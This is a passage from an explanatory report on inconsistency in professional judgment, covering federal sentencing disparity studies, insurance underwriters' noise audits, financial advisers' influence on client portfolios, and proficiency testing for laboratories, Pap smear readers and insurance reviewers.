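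### Fifty judges and twenty files

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes an experiment from the spring of 1974 in which federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont decided what sentences they would give defendants they had never met. The judges worked from presentence reports, the files in which probation officers describe a crime and the defendant's history. All 43 active judges took part, along with seven semi-retired ones. They received five reports a week for six weeks, none from cases they had sentenced themselves.

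Twenty of the reports came from real cases that probation officers had picked because judges would not find them unusual. The table gives the sentences for five of these cases and omits most fines and any probation that followed prison.

| Crime | Most severe | Median | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or a related offense | 20 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 10 years | 5 years |
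| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 3 years | Probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | Probation | Probation |
| Perjury | 1 year | Probation | Fine |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, they disagreed about prison in 12 cases, so the disagreement did not come only from a few eccentric judges. For the bank robbery, at least six judges chose 15 years or more and at least six chose five years.

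Experience as a judge made no clear difference, and sentences varied far more among judges in the same district than between districts. In the Eastern District of New York, judges normally discussed each sentence with two colleagues before deciding. All ten had done this for at least two years, yet when they sentenced the bank robber without consulting each other, their sentences ranged from five to 15 years. The discussions had not given the judges a common approach, though they may have improved the sentences in the cases discussed.

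One weakness of the experiment is that it was done on paper, so the judges knew nobody would serve the sentences. A few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests haste. Partridge and Eldridge checked whether unfamiliar cases caused the disagreement by looking only at eight common types of crime and at judges with at least five years' experience, but the disagreement was about as wide. They also pointed out that the experiment removed one source of variation in real cases, since two probation officers may describe similar defendants differently.

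Parole is a more serious problem. At the time, officials could release a federal prisoner long before the end of the sentence, and some judges may have chosen long terms because they expected this. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different assumptions about how long the defendant would serve. But those assumptions cannot explain why one judge chose prison and another chose probation.

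Other experiments with identical files also found wide disagreement. In 1977, Austin and Williams published a survey in which 47 judges sentenced five hypothetical cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from 30 days in prison with a $100 fine to five years in prison, according to a passage from *Noise* that Econlib quotes.

### Few judges were always harsh

Partridge and Eldridge ranked 50 judges from most to least severe in each of 13 cases and found only three who were consistent, two of them severe and one lenient. If judges simply ranged from harsh to soft, as people often imagine, most of the variation in their sentences would be level noise. A judge who was always in the middle would have an average rank of 25.5, and 29 judges averaged within three places of that. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in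 at least one other. One of them gave the lightest sentence in one case and the second heaviest in another.

The judges' published average ranks allow a rough estimate of level noise, the differences in their general severity or leniency. If no judge were generally harsher or more lenient than another and ranks varied randomly from case to case, the averages over 13 cases would have a variance of about 16. The actual variance is about 36. The extra 20 reflects level noise and is only about a tenth of the variance of individual ranks, which is 208. The rest is a mixture of pattern noise, which depends on the kind of case, and occasion noise.

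The experiment can't separate those two, because each judge saw each file only once. Partridge and Eldridge thought that every judge might have had a rational and consistent approach that differed from the others'. Bartolomeo and colleagues later interviewed 264 federal judges for *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), which supports this view. They found widespread disagreement about hypothetical cases, but concluded that judges do not improvise each sentence. If so, a good part of the variation is stable pattern noise, and a judge would often repeat a sentence that most colleagues would reject.

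### A rule to make judges agree

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in Manhattan, helped organize the 1974 experiment. A year earlier, in his book *Criminal Sentences*, he had called judges' sentencing power "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that professes the rule of law. Federal law set a maximum for each crime, but judges could choose almost any sentence below it, and higher courts rarely interfered.

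Frankel's argument gained support from both parties. Liberals objected to unequal treatment, and conservatives also objected to lenient judges. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a Republican, sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. It aimed to prevent "unwarranted disparities" between defendants with similar records and similar crimes, though Congress never defined which disparities were unwarranted. The Act abolished parole and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines, which applied to crimes committed after November 1, 1987.

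To use the guidelines, a judge works out two scores. The offense level reflects the crime and its circumstances, such as the amount of drugs or money involved, and the criminal history category reflects past convictions. The judge then looks up both scores in a table with 258 boxes, each containing a range of sentences. The top of each range is about 25% above the bottom, so a range that starts at 40 months ends at about 50.

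Under the original rules, judges could go outside the range in only two situations. A prosecutor could ask for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped convict someone else, or the judge could explain in writing that the case had an important feature the guidelines did not adequately cover. By the mid-1990s, judges used the first exception in nearly 20% of cases and the second in another 10% to 12%, so the guidelines were less rigid in practice than they appear in the table.

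### The gap between judges before and after the guidelines

Anderson and colleagues tested whether the guidelines made judges more consistent, using real cases from 26 federal court offices. They interviewed court clerks to confirm that cases went to judges at random, and excluded offices where judges did not receive similar shares of drug, fraud and violent cases. This left 77,201 cases filed between 1981 and 1993.

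The measure of disparity is the expected difference between two judges' average sentences, divided by the average sentence in their office. Acquittals and dismissals count as zero months because clerks assigned cases before anyone knew who would be convicted.

| | 1986–87 | 1988–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 29 months | 35 months |
| Expected gap between two judges | 17% | 11% |
| The same gap in months | 4.9 | 3.9 |

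The gap fell by about a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months, because sentences became longer.

These figures already allow for chance. In 1986–87 the judges' raw averages differed by about 31%. But when Anderson and colleagues reassigned the same sentences to judges at random, so that no real difference remained, the averages still differed by about 24%. A single 20-year sentence can noticeably raise the average of a judge who has only 80 cases. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the real difference was 17%.

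It is less certain that the guidelines caused the decline. In 1986 Congress had also introduced mandatory minimum sentences for most drug crimes, which restricted judges in the same years, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that these contributed substantially. Only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 fell under the guidelines. The most cautious comparison, which used the same judges in both periods and left out 1988, shows a fall from 17% to 13%, which could be due to chance. In two earlier studies of three districts each, the gap narrowed in some places but not in others. But Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, who followed 42 judges in nine offices, found that the share of the variation in sentences explained by the judge's identity fell from 2.3% in 1984–85 to 1.1% ten years later.

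The judge can matter more than those small percentages suggest. Most variation in sentences comes from differences between the crimes, as it should, and comparing judges' averages misses much of their disagreement. Suppose one judge gives drug dealers four years and embezzlers two, while a colleague does the opposite. If each handles equal numbers of both crimes, both average three years and the measured gap is zero, although every defendant's sentence depends heavily on which judge hears the case. The 17% and 11% therefore measure only level noise, which was a small part of the disagreement in 1974. Narrow sentencing ranges probably reduced pattern noise too, but comparing averages can't confirm that.

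Abolishing parole may also have offset some of the benefit. Parole officials had used their own table, based on the crime and the prisoner's record, to decide when to release people. This may have evened out some of the differences between judges, so the time prisoners served may have varied less before 1987 than their sentences did. Anderson and colleagues did not measure time served.

### After the guidelines became advisory

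In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines were not mandatory. Judges must still calculate the guideline range first, as Lee explains in Law360, but they may then choose a sentence outside it. If binding guidelines had kept judges' sentences similar, the differences between judges should have grown after the ruling.

Differences between judges grew, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019), which compared judges within each of 30 cities over three periods. The last row of the table is estimated from the standard deviations, assuming that judges' averages follow a bell curve.

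| Percentage points | 2005–2007 | 2007–2011 | 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between harshest and most lenient judge | 18.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Standard deviation of the judges | 5.8 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Expected gap between two judges picked at random | 6.5 | 8.7 | 9.4 |

The Commission calculates how far each sentence is above or below the minimum of the guideline range, as a percentage. If the minimum is 50 months and the judge gives 40, the difference is −20%. The Commission then averages these percentages for each judge and compares the result with the city average. Two judges who average 10% and 37.6% below the minimum are 27.6 percentage points apart. If both followed their usual tendencies in a case with a 50-month minimum, one would give 45 months and the other about 31. A spread of 18.2 points would mean a difference of about nine months in the same case.

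The spread depends on only two judges per city and tends to be larger in cities with more judges. The Commission also calculated the standard deviation, which is based on all the judges, for the 27 cities that had at least five judges in every period. The standard deviation rose by 43%, compared with 52% for the spread, so the increase is not due only to a few extreme judges. Over the whole period, the spread grew in 25 of the 30 cities, though more slowly after 2011.

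Chicago had one of the wider spreads. Law360 reports that its 24 judges differed by up to 49.5 points in the last period, and that the Commission left out cases where a mandatory minimum or the defendant's cooperation limited the judge's choice. The average Chicago sentence went from 10% below the guidelines in 2005–2007 to 28% below in 2011–2017, according to VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities*. Some judges evidently used their new freedom much more than others.

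The Commission's figures start after *Booker*, so they include no baseline from the years when the guidelines were binding. No federal courts kept binding guidelines for comparison, and new judges joined the courts during those 13 years. But the gap between judges had narrowed when the guidelines took effect, and it widened steadily after they became advisory, as one would expect if binding rules reduce inconsistency. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inter-District Report* (2020) found that differences between regions grew as well.

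More recent figures come from TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University. Its *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared 873 judges in 159 courthouses who had sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In half of the courthouses, the highest and lowest of the judges' median sentences were at least 16 months apart.

| Courthouse | Judges | Lowest median | Highest median |
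|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 23 | 0 months | 64 months |
| Manhattan | 33 | 0 months | 45 months |
| Chicago | 22 | 24 months | 52.5 months |
| San Diego | 16 | 10 months | 30 months |
| Miami | 12 | 21 months | 37 months |

In seven courthouses, the judges' median sentences did not differ. Judges there may still disagree about individual cases, because two judges with the same median sentence can treat particular crimes very differently.

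TRAC's gaps are much larger than the 3.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found, but the measures are not comparable. TRAC compares the most extreme judges in each courthouse rather than a typical pair, and does not subtract the differences that chance would produce. Its researchers also warn that courts do not always assign cases at random, especially to semi-retired judges, who may take on specialized work, and they avoid calling the differences unwarranted.

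### Did the guidelines move the inconsistency elsewhere?

When judges have to follow a table, the people who supply the facts and charges gain influence. A prosecutor may be able to choose between a charge with a ten-year minimum and one that leads to about five years. In a drug investigation, an undercover agent often decides how much to buy, and the amount helps determine the sentence. Probation officers advise the judge on how the guidelines apply. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency among these people may have become more important, and perhaps more common, under the guidelines.

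Prosecutors differed in how they used their power to request lower sentences for defendants who cooperated. In 1994, judges reduced sentences for cooperation in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. Comparing judges within one courthouse would not reveal this difference, because those judges all receive cases from the same prosecutors' office.

Defenders of the guidelines can reply that even before 1987, a sentence depended on which charges the prosecutor chose, and then also on which judge the clerk picked. Making judges more consistent reduces the second source of variation. Whether defendants gained overall depends on how much the prosecutors' influence grew, which Anderson and colleagues did not measure. Advisory guidelines let judges offset an unusually harsh charge, unless it carries a mandatory minimum. But some judges will do so and others won't, which brings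 back part of the inconsistency the guidelines were meant to remove.

Another objection is that the guidelines treated unlike cases alike. For years they discouraged judges from considering a defendant's background, such as a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness. If every judge ignores a defendant's illness, their sentences will be similar, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. Sentences also became longer on average, so critics can argue that some of the consistency came from eliminating lenient sentences, including deserved ones.

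Evidence from the states suggests that guidelines need not have this effect. *Pew Charitable Trust Fund Study re Consistency and Fairness in Sentencing* covers Minnesota, Michigan and Virginia, whose guidelines differ in how strictly they bind judges. It found that judges gave similar sentences in similar cases and different sentences in different ones. Narrower ranges made sentences only slightly more predictable, so a state may be able to give judges considerable freedom without losing much consistency.

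The conclusion still depends on who decides which cases are similar. Anderson and colleagues criticize a 1991 Sentencing Commission study on these grounds, because it sorted cases by the factors in the federal guidelines and then found less disparity once judges had to follow those guidelines. Such a study cannot show whether the guidelines left out something important.

In 2025 the Commission removed all its guidance on defendants' backgrounds. Meixner (2026), in *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*, argues that judges now have complete discretion over how to weigh a defendant's background. He also criticizes the old guidance for telling judges that background should not matter in most cases, so returning to it would not solve the problem he describes. The effect on consistency could be small, because the guidelines were already advisory and some judges may have been ignoring the old guidance.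 The Commission could check by repeating its 30-city comparison on cases from before and after the amendment.

### What a lawyer can predict

Judges decide cases, but lawyers advise clients on whether to accept a plea bargain or settle a claim. That advice usually depends on predicting what a court would do or estimating what the claim is worth. Two lawyers may give the same client different predictions or estimates. Studies of sentencing can't measure that variation because they record only judges' decisions.

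Differences between judges help explain why sentences are difficult to predict. Before a case has a judge, a lawyer in Philadelphia has to allow for typical sentences ranging from no prison to more than five years. Once the clerk has assigned a judge, the lawyer can look up that judge's record, but the 1974 experiment suggests that a judge's general severity is a poor guide to any one case. A lawyer who has often appeared before the judge may know how he or she responds to particular crimes. A lawyer who knows the judge less well might give different advice on the same facts without being careless.

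To measure how much lawyers differ from one another, researchers have to give many of them the same file. *Examining Local Legal Culture* (online 2018) describes a study that did this in four criminal courts. Judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers read 12 hypothetical cases and answered questions about how the court should handle each one, how quickly, and with what sentence. Their answers are not forecasts, because lawyers may expect a sentence quite different from the one they consider appropriate.

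In a noise audit of legal advice, each lawyer would have to make a prediction, such as the probability of conviction, the likely sentence or the amount a court would award. If the cases were real and had reached judgment, the organizers could compare the predictions with the outcomes and measure bias as well as noise. But those cases would not be typical, because many clients settle or plead guilty, often on their lawyer's advice, and nobody learns what the court would have decided.

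## How much do financial advice and insurance prices depend on who gives them?

An insurer can run a noise audit more easily than a law firm could because an underwriter reads a file and sets a single number, the premium. The best-known example was at a large insurance company in 2015.

### The insurer's noise audit

*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman and Sibony, 2021) describes how 48 underwriters at one company set premiums from realistic summaries of risks, as they did in their jobs. The company's executives expected two competent underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the average of the two premiums.

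According to strategy+business, the 55% is a median, so half of the differences were larger. The company also tested its claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay on each claim. Their median difference was 43%.

These percentages are the difference between two premiums divided by their average, so they understate how much more a customer would pay for the higher one. When the difference is 10% of the average, the higher premium is about 11% more than the lower. At 43% it is 55% more, and at 55% it is 76% more.

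The executives' estimate was typical. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much experts' judgments would vary, the median answer was also 10%.

### Do the published figures agree?

The raw data from the audit are not public, so the only way to check it is to compare the descriptions that Kahneman and his co-authors have given at different times. In a 2018 interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman said the cases were routine but expensive ones, in which the company insured financial firms against fraud. He put the number of underwriters at 50.

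In a 2016 Harvard Business Review article, Kahneman and colleagues report audits of two financial services organizations, called A and B. Managers in each organization wrote the case files. Employees spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four cases, and everyone took part on the same day so that word could not spread. The organizers did not tell them the study was about consistency, which reduced the risk that they would compare answers.

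| Account | Who took part | Difference between two people |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 book and essay | 48 underwriters | 55% (median) |
| 2021 book | Claims adjusters | 43% (median) |
| 2018 interview | About 50 underwriters | 50% |
| 2018 interview | Claims unit | 58% |
| 2016 article | About 70 professionals in A | 48% (average) |
| 2016 article | About 50 professionals in B | 60% (average) |

The article doesn't identify A or B as the insurer in the book, so the two may describe separate or overlapping audits. The interview seems to describe the same audit as the book, but it reverses which group was noisier. The book gives 55% for the underwriters and 43% for the claims staff, whereas the interview gives 50% and 58%. If the interview used averages where the book used medians, a few very large differences might explain the claims staff's higher figure, but not the underwriters' lower one. Kahneman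 may have been quoting from memory.

The 55% figure is therefore less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. But every version lies between 43% and 60%, well above the 5% to 10% that executives in A and B expected, so the main finding does not depend on which version is right.

These accounts all come from one group of researchers, and some may rest on the same data. Pui and Feddersen (2022), in *So, you think you can underwrite?*, provide some outside support. They surveyed underwriters using imitations of real cases, and report that underwriters may expect an average colleague's estimate of a risk's cost to differ from their own by 27%, when the actual difference is as much as 79%. They don't say how many people took part. These underwriters expected more disagreement than the executives did, but only about a third of the actual amount.

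### Why experience doesn't help

In organization A, employees with at least five years on the job differed by 46% on average, compared with 48% for the whole group. In B, experienced employees differed by 62%, compared with 60% for the whole group. Experience also made no clear difference among the federal judges who sentenced from identical files.

Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of feedback. Drivers and chess players quickly see the results of their mistakes, so skilled ones come to judge situations alike. Loan officers may wait years to learn whether a loan was a good one, and they almost never learn what happened to the applicants they refused. Similarly, Pui and Feddersen write that underwriters often don't know whether their past estimates were too high or too low.

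Many insurers require a second underwriter to review large risks, which should catch some extreme prices. But the reviewer usually sees the first underwriter's view of the case, and Pui and Feddersen warn that this can keep the reviewer from considering other views. Elmore's trial found the same problem among pathologists who saw a colleague's diagnosis before giving their own.

Independent judgments would work better. Averaging 12 underwriters' assessments of a risk would reduce the noise by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12, if their errors were independent. Kahneman said in the 2018 interview that this would eliminate the noise, but a typical difference of 55% between two underwriters would still be about 16% between two panels of 12. To reach the 10% that executives expected between individuals, each panel would need about 30 underwriters.

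### What inconsistent prices cost

Customers rarely see two prices from one insurer. Kahneman and colleagues describe an exception, in which a longtime customer of a global financial firm accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

Noise also affects which policies an insurer sells. Suppose the right premium for a risk is $12,000 a year, and competitors charge that. Half of the insurer's underwriters quote $9,500 and the other half quote $14,500. Customers who get the low quote accept it, and those who get the high quote buy elsewhere. The insurer then undercharges by $2,500 on every policy it sells, even though its quotes are unbiased on average.

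The estimates of the total cost are executives' guesses, and nobody compared them with actual losses. One senior executive at the insurer in the book put the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars. For the 2016 article, executives at one organization estimated the cost of valuing a $100,000 case at $115,000 or at $85,000. Added up over a year's cases, their estimates came to billions of dollars.

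### How much of a portfolio comes from the adviser?

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) examines what ordinary financial advisers' clients own, using records from four large Canadian financial institutions. The analysis covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients between 1999 and 2012, according to a summary by Alpha Architect (2017). The researchers calculated each client's risky share, the percentage of the portfolio in stocks. They also knew each client's age, income, occupation, financial knowledge, risk tolerance and investment horizon, meaning how long the money would stay invested.

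The researchers measured each adviser's influence by estimating an adviser fixed effect. Suppose that clients aged 45 with a moderate tolerance for risk hold 60% in stocks on average. If one adviser's clients consistently hold 8 percentage points more than similar people, that adviser's fixed effect is +8, and the prediction for a 45-year-old client with moderate risk tolerance rises to 68%. A fixed effect is a single number for each adviser, so it captures level noise but misses pattern noise, such as an adviser taking more risk than others with young clients and less with older ones.

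| What the prediction uses | Share of variation in clients' risky share explained |
|---|---|
| Client's characteristics | 12% |
| Adviser's identity | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

The first two figures add up to more than 30% because they overlap. For example, some advisers have mostly young clients, so the adviser's identity partly predicts the client's age. Adding the adviser's identity to a prediction based on the client's characteristics explains another 18% of the variation, one and a half times as much as the characteristics explain alone.

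An adviser at the 75th percentile puts about 20 percentage points more of a client's money into stocks than one at the 25th percentile. If the advisers' effects follow a bell curve, two advisers picked at random would differ by about 17 points on average, or $17,000 for a client investing $100,000.

Advisers do take their clients into account. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% in stocks on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. But portfolios varied so widely around these averages that a client's characteristics predicted their portfolio poorly. The 20-point gap between a fairly cautious adviser and a fairly bold one is half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients. Age had a smaller effect than this, with the share in stocks falling by only 5 to 10 points between age 40 and retirement.

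The adviser mattered even more for home bias, measured here as the share of stock investments in Canadian funds. Client characteristics explained only 4% of the variation, and adviser fixed effects explained another 24%.

### Do clients choose advisers who think like them?

Cautious people may pick cautious advisers, in which case an adviser's clients would have similar portfolios because the clients themselves are alike in ways the records don't show.

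Foerster and colleagues tested this with clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned. They left out clients who chose to switch, since those people might have changed their minds about risk. After the change, the clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. If the portfolios had reflected only the clients' own preferences, they should have stayed much the same.

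A second test also gave each client a fixed effect, which captures any lasting preference, even one that isn't in the records. In an earlier draft, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) found that client effects alone explained 30% of the variation among people who had changed advisers, and that adding adviser effects raised this to 45%. Matching between clients and advisers may explain some of the similarity, but given these tests, it is unlikely to explain most of it.

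Not all of the unexplained variation is noise. The records show what clients owned rather than what advisors recommended, and some clients ignore advice. Questionnaires may also have missed good reasons for an unusual portfolio, such as a large pension or a sick relative.

An adviser's own portfolio was the best predictor of a client's portfolio. More than half of the advisers kept their investments at the firm where they worked, so the researchers could compare these advisers' portfolios with their clients'. Advisers who took more risk with their own money also took more with their clients' money. An adviser may sincerely believe in the portfolio they recommend, but what suits a 50-year-old adviser with a good income may not suit a client who is about to retire.

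### Two different failures

The Canadian results combine two problems that are easy to confuse. Advisers may disagree about how to treat the same client, and one adviser may treat different clients alike. In the invented example below, three offices each have two advisers, and the numbers are the percentages each adviser would put in stocks.

| | Cautious client near retirement | Young client comfortable with risk |
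|---|---|---|
| Office 1, both advisers | 55 | 55 |
| Office 2, first adviser | 20 | 70 |
| Office 2, second adviser | 40 | 90 |
| Office 3, first adviser | 45 | 50 |
| Office 3, second adviser | 65 | 70 |

Office 1 is perfectly consistent but ignores the differences between its clients. The advisers in Office 2 respond strongly to the client but disagree with each other by 20 points. Those in Office 3 also disagree by 20 points and barely respond to the client. A noise audit that used only one client would give Office 1 a perfect score and the other two the same lower score. The auditor can distinguish Office 2 from Office 3 only by including clients who should receive different advice. Suitability rules, which require advice to fit the client, are aimed at advisers who ignore client differences, but they still leave room for advisers to disagree about the same client.

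The Canadian advisers had a milder form of the problems in Office 3. Their clients' portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than life cycle funds, which move from stocks into bonds as retirement approaches and hold the same mix for everyone retiring at the same time. The difference is $1,500 a year on $100,000. Most clients get little tailoring for the extra money they are paying, but an adviser can still be worth the money for other reasons. The 2014 draft mentions help with taxes, saving goals and anxiety about investing.

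### Undercover clients

Portfolio records don't show what an adviser said, so researchers can send trained people to pose as clients, a method known as mystery shopping or an audit study. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) used this method to test American advisers. The visitors arrived with different portfolios. Some had been chasing returns, which means buying whatever had recently done well. This makes money for advisers because it leads to more trading. Others held cheap index funds, which follow the market and earn an adviser little. A third group had a large holding in a single company's stock.

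A good adviser would have discouraged the first group and largely left the well-diversified index investors alone. The advisers instead encouraged chasing returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to visitors who already had a low-cost, well-diversified portfolio. They failed by treating different clients alike, and their advice was also biased toward what paid them. A client who sought a second opinion might well have received the same advice.

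Mullainathan and colleagues' results fit the common view that advisers give poor advice because they profit from it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) offers a different explanation. Most of the advisers in the study invested their own money in the same way, trading often, chasing returns and buying expensive funds. They would have no reason to do this if they only wanted commissions. Both explanations could be true, since people easily believe in what they profit from, but they suggest different remedies. Banning commissions would remove a conflict of interest without correcting a mistaken belief. Linnainmaa and colleagues also found that differences in advisers' beliefs cause substantial variation in the cost and quality of advice.

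Experts also disagree about what investments are worth. Kahneman and colleagues report that research has found experts' decisions to be highly variable in tasks such as valuing stocks and appraising real estate.

### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is a website or app that asks a client a few questions and uses a fixed formula to choose a portfolio. Unlike a language model giving investment advice, it has no occasion noise, and two clients of the same company who give the same answers will always get the same portfolio.

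Clients of different robo-adviser companies may get different advice. Studies cited in *Same Person, Different Advice* found that robo-advisers turn their questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways. Three simple invented formulas show how this can happen.

| Formula for the percentage in stocks | Cautious client aged 30 | Bold client aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minus age | 70 | 40 |
| 120 minus age | 90 | 60 |
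| 20 if cautious, 80 if bold | 20 | 80 |

The first two formulas always differ by 20 points, which is level noise between companies. The third ranks the clients in the opposite order because it depends only on their attitude to risk, while the others depend only on age. This is pattern noise, and it is larger here. The first and third formulas differ by 50 points for the younger client. A company that tested only its own formula would find no inconsistency, because the formula gives the same client the same result every time.

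For some decisions, such as lending, data could eventually show which formula is best, because lenders can see which borrowers default. But the right share of stocks depends partly on how much loss a client is prepared to accept, so investment results alone can't show which formula is best. Companies can therefore keep using very different formulas without any being clearly wrong.

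## What consistency do the professions require of their members?

Few professional rules limit how far two members may differ over the same client. The professions control inconsistency in other ways. Some rules set a threshold, such as requiring a laboratory to score at least 80% on a test. Some, like the law of medical negligence, define a range of acceptable judgments and let professionals choose within it. Others regulate the process, for example by requiring a second reader or written reasons, but don't restrict the conclusion.

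### Laboratories that must score 80%

US medical laboratories that perform moderately or highly complex tests must take part in proficiency testing. The Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) traces this requirement to a 1988 law on the accuracy and reliability of laboratory tests, which the government implemented through regulations in 1992. An approved program sends each laboratory samples, usually three times a year, and grades the results the laboratory reports, according to *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), a brochure from CMS, the agency that oversees laboratories.

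US federal regulations require laboratories to score at least 80% on most proficiency tests, or four samples out of five, and 100% on blood typing (eCFR online edition, *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests*). A laboratory that fails must correct the problem and document how it did so. Failing two testing events in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful performance".

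The grader also needs to know the right answer. Under the rules in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, this is usually the answer that at least 80% of ten or more reference laboratories, or at least 80% of all participants, agree on. If neither group agrees well enough, the program can leave the sample ungraded. Numerical results are allowed a margin around the target. A blood glucose result may be off by 8% or 6 milligrams per deciliter, whichever is greater, so if the target is 100, any result from 92 to 108 passes. Two laboratories can therefore differ by 16% of the target and both pass, while the underwriters in Kahneman's audit typically differed by 55%.

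Five samples are a rough test. A laboratory that gets 70% of samples right would pass a five-sample event 53% of the time. It would have about a 46% chance of failing at least two of the three events in a year.

### A yearly exam for people who read Pap smears

Proficiency testing normally grades the laboratory, but for Pap smears it grades each person who examines them. A Pap smear is a sample of cervical cells that laboratories check for signs of cancer. Technicians called cytotechnologists usually screen the slides before a pathologist interprets them.

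Everyone who reads Pap smears must take a yearly two-hour test of ten slides and score at least 90%. People who fail take a second test within 45 days of learning the result. If they fail again, they need extra training, and the laboratory must have someone re-examine every slide they read until they pass a 20-slide test. After a third failure, they must stop reading Pap smears until they have completed 35 hours of education and passed another 20-slide test.

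The scoring penalizes some mistakes more than others. The table shows the outcome for a pathologist who makes one mistake in ten slides.

| Correct answer | Pathologist's answer | Points for the slide | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade abnormality | High-grade abnormality or cancer | 5 | 95%, pass |
| Normal | High-grade abnormality or cancer | 0 | 90%, pass |
| High-grade abnormality or cancer | Normal | −5 | 85%, fail |

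One false alarm is acceptable, but one missed high-grade abnormality means failing the test.

The test also avoids slides on which experts disagree. At least three pathologists must all agree on each slide, and a biopsy must confirm any that show cancer or a precancerous change. This makes the grading fairer but leaves out many of the borderline cases that cause most disagreement in practice, so a pathologist could pass every year and still contradict colleagues about those cases.

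Pathologists objected when the government began enforcing the exam nationally in 2005. Critics said that it was too frequent, that three pathologists were too few to validate a slide, and that it tested individuals even though laboratories work in teams. California Healthline's *Bill Seeks Moratorium on Pap Test Proficiency Exams for Providers* describes a bill that would have suspended the exam and changed it to reflect this teamwork. The regulations still included the yearly individual test in August 2026.

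Failure rates have fallen since then. The table compares the first-attempt results in *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* with the 2025 figures in CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

| | Failed in 2005 | Failed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 7% | 3% |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 10% | 3% |
| Pathologists working without one | 33% | 16% |
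| Everyone tested | 9% | 3% |

The exam may have made people better at reading slides, but they may also have become familiar with its format, and some weaker readers may have stopped doing the work. The number of people tested fell from 12,831 to 8,535, and the number of pathologists working without a cytotechnologist fell from 468 to 183. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether mistakes on real patients' slides also became rarer.

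Pathologists who work without a cytotechnologist have consistently failed the Pap proficiency test more often than those who work with one. CAP Today's *Pap proficiency testing* presents this as evidence for the value of teamwork. The test rules partly support that interpretation, because a pathologist who normally works with a cytotechnologist may take the exam on slides that a cytotechnologist has already screened, so the comparison is partly between one reader and two. But pathologists who work alone may also differ in other ways, such as how many Pap smears they read.

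### The tests insurers give their reviewers

US health insurers employ nurses and doctors to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether the insurer will pay for it. Many insurers seek accreditation from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which requires them to check these reviewers' consistency. NCQA's *UM Accreditation 2026*, a draft released for comment in early 2025, includes a standard called "Consistency in Applying Criteria", which requires insurers to evaluate at least once a year how consistently their reviewers apply the written criteria. The insurer must use either invented cases or a sample of past decisions, and must act on any opportunity to improve.

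NCQA sets no pass mark in this standard, so an insurer whose reviewers often disagree can still meet it by measuring the disagreement and working to reduce it. Insurers choose their own pass marks, and three published policies all use 90%.

- Blue Shield Promise's *Inter-Rater Reliability Process* (2024) requires reviewers at this Californian health plan to pass at least two tests a year with 90%. New staff must pass before they can work unsupervised. Anyone who fails gets training and another test, and passing is a condition of employment.
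- Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2024) sets a goal of 90% for experienced staff and 85% for those in their first year.
- MCHP's *Interrater Reliability* describes a check of eight randomly chosen files per reviewer. A score below 90% can lead to further checks.

California appears to have made 90% a legal requirement for reviews of mental health and addiction treatment, under a law it passed in 2020.

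Despite their name, Blue Shield Promise's "inter-rater reliability" tests compare each reviewer with an answer key rather than with other reviewers. They work because the reviewers apply detailed written guidelines. When a nurse finds that a case doesn't meet the guidelines, the correct answer is to refer it to a medical director. A doctor advising a patient on whether to have surgery usually has no answer key.

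If the guidelines are too strict, reviewers with high scores will all refuse the same necessary treatment. The insurer also chooses the test, sets the pass mark and benefits financially from refusals. As a partial safeguard, NCQA's draft would make insurers report how often appeals overturn their refusals. Many successful appeals could reveal an error that all the reviewers share.

### Any practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts

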